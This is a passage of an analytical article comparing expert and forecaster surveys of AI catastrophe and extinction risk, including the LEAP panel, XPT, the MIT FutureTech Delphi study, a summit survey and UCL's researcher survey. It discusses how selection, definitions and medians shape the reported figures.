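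Panelists may also imagine a less strange world than the rapid scenario describes. LEAP's tenth wave, held in June and July 2026, asked about the benefits of AI under the same assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Experts gave growth of 10% or more only a one in ten chance. Many people who worry about AI would expect machines that outperform every worker to transform the economy far more than that. Experts who expect such machines to have moderate economic effects would naturally expect moderate dangers too.

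#### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

FRI also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The experts' median was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 with no assumption about progress, and 15% by 2100 assuming rapid progress. FRI calculated AI's share of the risk by dividing each person's probability for AI by their probability for any cause. The median share for this century was about 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

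Subtracting the medians gives a rough estimate of five percentage points for other dangers, both if progress is rapid (15 − 10) and with no assumption about progress (10 − 5). The experts as a group don't seem to expect very capable AI to make pandemics or wars less deadly.

The share attributed to AI depends on how people assign blame. Participants who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share rejected this argument and treated other dangers as substantial risks in their own right. For example, a war that begins over an old dispute but in which both sides use AI to choose targets could be attributed to AI or to other causes.

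The experts consider a catastrophe from any cause less likely than Metaculus users do, but they attribute a larger share of the risk to AI. Metaculus users put the chance of such a catastrophe at 33% in October 2025, and AI's share of the risk at 25% by June 2026.

#### Smaller disasters

FRI's article gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for experts, but it includes all three groups' forecasts for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

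Superforecasters were thus more worried than experts about a moderate disaster, although in the XPT they were far less worried than experts about extinction. The two views are compatible because superforecasters can find plenty of past accidents that killed around fifty people, and many plane crashes have killed more. A catastrophe would have to kill about 16 million times as many people.

Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurs, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts and about 18% for superforecasters. In early 2025 a Manifold market put the chance of AI causing a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030 at 32%, about twice as high as either group's figure, even though that outcome is harder to reach. The market counted deliberate misuse, which LEAP's panelists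 also listed among the possible causes.

The experts most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon less often. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected yearly losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

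The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the question's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that 50% was not too high.

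Another question covered the spread of authoritarianism, a harm that death counts leave out. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies China and Russia as authoritarian. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classified as authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more such cases argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Most surveys' definitions of disempowerment would exclude this loss of political freedom because other people would cause it.

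### How much would shorter timelines add?

The conditional forecasts make it possible to estimate how far the overall risk should rise when people come to expect faster progress. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress the other 75%. With the medians for 2100, the overall risk is:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If the chance of rapid progress doubles to 50%, the risk becomes:

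0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

Doubling the chance of rapid progress therefore raises the risk by half. Each shift of ten percentage points from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk, and certainty of rapid progress would raise it to only 10%.

The forecasts that experts made without assuming a pace of progress can be used to check the example's 25% chance of rapid progress. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the medians of those forecasts would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress based on the figures for 2030, 25% based on those for 2050, and 38% based on those for 2100. Because the 2100 figure is higher than 25%, the example gives 4% by 2100, while the experts gave 5%.

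Leaving out moderate progress is one reason for the mismatch. If one treats the vote shares from the first wave as probabilities, despite the problems with that, the overall medians imply a risk of about 4.4% by 2100 under moderate progress. This is between the figures for slow and rapid progress, as it should be, and so are the implied figures for 2030 and 2050.

A deeper problem is that medians don't combine in this way. The person with the middle answer to one question may be far from the middle on another. Suppose a panel has three members:

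| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Cleo | 25% | 10% | 40% | 17.5% |
| **Median** | **25%** | **2%** | **10%** | **2.5%** |

The medians in the first three columns are the numbers from the example, and the formula turns them into 4%, but the true median of the overall risk is 2.5%. The effect of shorter timelines on a published median also depends on whose timelines shorten. If Ben alone became certain of rapid progress, Ben's overall risk would rise to 3% and the median would rise with it, but if Cleo alone did, the median would not change.

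The worked example suggests that even a large shift in expectations about 2030 should add only a few percentage points to the experts' estimate for this century. Such a shift may be under way, because Metaculus users moved their forecast date for AGI more than two years earlier in the months after the survey wave closed.

### Why the XPT's experts gave 12%

LEAP has published only one set of catastrophe forecasts, so they cannot show whether the panel's views have changed. The closest earlier comparison is with the XPT's AI experts, whose median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, more than twice the LEAP figure.

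| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% |
| Statistic | Median | Median |
| Respondents | 29 or 30 AI experts | A panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers |
| Recruitment | People who applied to join a tournament on existential risk | Prominent people whom FRI wanted for a panel on AI in general |
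| Effort | Up to four months, with team discussion | A median of 44 minutes per survey in the early waves |
| Cause | AI | AI "directly" |

Almost everything except the statistic and the size of the disaster changed, and several of the changes would tend to lower the answer, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried. People who volunteer to spend months on existential risk are likely to take it more seriously than economists who answer a monthly survey. The word "directly" may also exclude catastrophes in which people kill with AI's help.

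The XPT and LEAP figures for 2030 are almost equal, but the XPT's experts were looking eight years ahead and LEAP's only four and a half. If the risk is spread evenly over those years, LEAP's experts saw about 50% more risk per year, so the 2030 figures don't simply show falling concern either. LEAP's estimates are lower only for the more distant future, where forecasts probably depend more on a respondent's general outlook than on recent news.

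LEAP's experts also gave higher figures than the XPT's superforecasters, who had put the risk at 2.13% by 2100. The estimates of LEAP's experts, who have a broad range of backgrounds, therefore fell between those of the two groups from 2022.

### Forecasts after the ninth wave

The tenth wave covered only benefits and produced no new catastrophe figures, so in September 2026 FRI was still quoting the medians from the ninth. That month it added the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which puts similar questions to four leading AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reports the median of their answers.

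| Outcome | Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | LEAP experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' estimates of the danger this century are about twice as high as the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the models' forecasts some credence because, in July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But a benchmark can only score questions that have resolved, so the models' skill at forecasting 2100 is as untested as anyone else's. The models were presumably also trained on published forecasts, including the XPT's, so their 12.3% may partly reflect the 12% that the XPT's experts gave. Their forecasts also differ widely from one another, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for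 2050.

FRI also tested how faster AI progress would affect the models' forecasts. Each model first forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, as measured by an index that combines many tests. FRI then had each model assume a result at the upper quartile of its own forecast, which is faster progress than it expected but not extraordinarily fast. Under that assumption, the models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

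## Other expert surveys of 2025 and 2026

Recent expert surveys of AI risk have produced very different figures, and much of the difference comes from who answered and what counted as a disaster. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. Specialists in AI risk rated most of the 24 dangers they considered at least 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Leaders of the movement to prevent human extinction gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or disempowerment this century. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

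### The MIT FutureTech Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, without names, and the experts can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. The rounds also help clear up disagreements that arise only because experts interpret a definition differently.

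The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a three-round study between September and November 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Members needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

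The 24 risks ranged from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

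The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for some of the risks that experts rated highly.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

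Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, but only five reached at least 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

The count of 18 is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information, one of the 18 risks, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The percentages are also means, and experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level, so a worried minority could account for much of the total.

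Each expert had to imagine the details of the mitigations from a one-sentence description, so the second column doesn't estimate what any particular policy would achieve.

#### A catastrophe without deaths

The scale covers ten types of harm, and MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level reached by any type. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, as do financial losses of at least $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy, and a worldwide loss of privacy. The estimated chance of false information causing a catastrophe could therefore be 12.8% even if few experts expected it to kill a million people.

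The usual definition of an AI catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower, and the study also counts some events that kill no one. For example, it would count a 2029 attack in which criminals used AI against banks' payment systems and caused $120 billion in losses but no deaths. An expert could consistently give that attack a 20% chance and an event that kills more than 800 million people a 0.3% chance, so comparing the two figures wouldn't show whether one panel was more worried than the other.

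The financial threshold is not far above present losses. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already seemed to cause more damage than that. It is also unclear from the question whether experts should add up losses over the five years. If they should, losses of $20 billion a year would meet the threshold. Americans alone reported losing more than that to cybercrime in 2025, though only some of those crimes involved AI.

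The answers of LEAP's experts implied a roughly 16% chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031, which makes the Delphi figures look less extreme.

#### Eighteen risks do not make one forecast

The study had no question about the overall probability of catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from the 18 separate estimates without knowing how much the risks overlap. If someone used AI to build a biological weapon, for example, that could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 figures mostly described the same few events, the combined chance might be little more than the highest single figure, about 21%.

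The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) avoids this mistake by reporting "at least a 10 per cent" chance of a catastrophic outcome. However, it introduces the results with "If no action is taken", which could suggest a world without precautions. The experts rated a scenario in which existing precautions continue.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. The organisers invited 826 people from their own list or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about the risks in their own specialty. All three rounds took place within one autumn, too short a period to show how opinion changes as AI advances,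 and the researchers suggest repeating such a study over time.

### The Summit on Existential Security

A February 2026 survey covered a group with even stronger ties to the subject, the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small gathering for leaders in AI safety and the prevention of human extinction. Before the 2026 event, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The organisers published results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

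| Statistic | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Year with a 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 2033 |
| Mean | 34% | 2034 |
| Middle half of answers | 14–50% | 2031–2036 |
| Full range | 5–95% | 2027–2045 |

Nine people put the risk at 70% or more, which helps to explain why the mean is well above the median.

The risk question did not mention AI, so the 25% also covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and every other cause. AI probably accounts for most of it in this group, but the survey didn't measure how much. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One counted only futures in which hardly any human values survive. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A median of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the typical attendee expected a one-in-four chance of everyone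 dying.

For the second question, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. The automation had to be feasible, but employers did not have to adopt it. Some respondents said they gave later dates because of the need for robots. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

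#### A weak link between dates and danger

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates would account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the link could be moderate or absent.

Nobody in the group gave a date for AGI after 2045, so the correlation reflects only differences between people who expect it in five years and people who expect it in ten or fifteen. Someone who changed their date from 2090 to 2033 might revise their risk estimate much more than the correlation suggests.

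The dates by which attendees expected AGI were more clearly related to their priorities. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected it later leaned towards devoting fewer, and their answers pulled the group's average slightly in that direction. In contrast, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. People can consider one danger serious and still think another is more neglected, so these preferences are compatible with the high risk estimates.

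### How selection raises the estimates

People who believe that humanity is in danger are more likely to spend their careers trying to protect it. This can produce very high estimates even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose that 1,000 researchers hold one of three views, and that the more worried they are, the more likely they are to take a job in AI safety. These numbers are invented:

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who take a safety job | Number in safety jobs |
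|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 30% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **61** |

In the example, the median among all 1,000 researchers is 2% and the mean is 7.2%. Among the 61 in safety jobs, the median is 30% and the mean is about 22%. Nobody changed their mind after taking the job. A survey of the safety workers would describe that group accurately but greatly overstate the estimates of researchers as a whole.

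Selection affects timelines too. A person who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to work on its dangers now. The summit's early AGI dates and high risk estimates may therefore both partly reflect who chose this work, so neither confirms the other.

Colleagues can influence each other's answers, and some attendees had read one another's memos before they answered. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, shown them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that many would already have thought about these questions. The same critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another critic said that the views of academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development,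 among others, were missing or underrepresented. Including more people from both groups could have moved the median in either direction.

People outside the field can also be a self-selected sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted the ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the ESPAI's researchers. The Harvard survey came more than two years later, worded the question slightly differently, and had people choose from bands instead of typing a number. Those differences may have contributed to the higher estimates, but the people who decided to attend were probably much more worried than average to begin with. Their median was also about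 twice that of the summit's specialists, so expertise alone can't explain high estimates.

#### What a selected group can show

The summit survey is still good evidence of what its respondents believe. Those beliefs matter whether or not they are correct, because some respondents lead organisations and help to shape the field's priorities. Most respondents think humanity will probably avoid extinction or disempowerment this century, contrary to a common caricature of people who work on existential risk. Half put the chance of either outcome at 25% or less, and about a quarter put it at 14% or less.

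Selection does not prove that the group is wrong. People who study a danger for years may understand it better than people who spend a few minutes on a questionnaire. Either selection or better understanding could explain the group's high estimates. The ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject gave a higher median than the whole sample, but they might have learned something alarming, or taken an interest because they were already alarmed.

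A survey could begin to separate selection from the effect of studying the arguments by following people from before they entered the field. If their estimates rose as they studied, selection could not be the whole explanation, though social pressure might explain the rise. The summit survey questioned participants only once, so it could not measure such changes.

### What AI researchers worry about most

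Researchers at University College London surveyed a much broader group but did not ask for probabilities. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, appeared in March 2025. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed the answers about risk in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The survey's answers are older than those from the Delphi study and the summit.

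The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had recently written preprints on AI. It analysed 4,260 responses, about 53% more than the 2023 ESPAI received. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which includes all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts gives 4%, counting only those whose answers reached the final analysis. Both rates are well below the ESPAI's 15%.

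Respondents most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of negative effects that AI could have on people's lives. They also answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers, assigning each to up to three categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
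| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The headline figure depends on how these categories are drawn. Fear that "rogue AI" would take over counted under existential risk, while worry about entrusting important decisions to AI without knowing whether it shares our interests counted under alignment and control. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment total at most 8.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would still be a small minority, but close to the share for misinformation. Answers about malicious use could also include fears of engineered plagues.

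#### A small share and a 5% median

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, a member of the team, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is stronger than the survey question supports, because the question asked only for a single greatest worry. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The 3.4% is a share of respondents, so it is compatible with the ESPAI's median of 5%, which is a probability.

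O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities obscures the diversity and uncertainty of their views. The first objection has some merit, but the second is weaker. Probability questions can record a wide spread of views, as the ESPAI's did, although they can't show why people disagree or whether they have a considered view. The open question captures the range of concerns better, but it can't show whether someone dismisses extinction or gives it a one in ten chance.

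About half of the survey's respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, though they did not necessarily expect it soon. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought that the risks were greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result can't be turned into a probability, because a researcher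 might support a slowdown over a 2% risk of extinction, a 40% risk, or unemployment.

#### The 2024 ESPAI results

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the long-delayed results of the fourth ESPAI, the 2024 round, which had a little over half as many respondents as the 2023 round. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that researchers' expected dates moved earlier again, but "unsafe" doesn't indicate whether the median risk estimate rose, fell or stayed at 5%.
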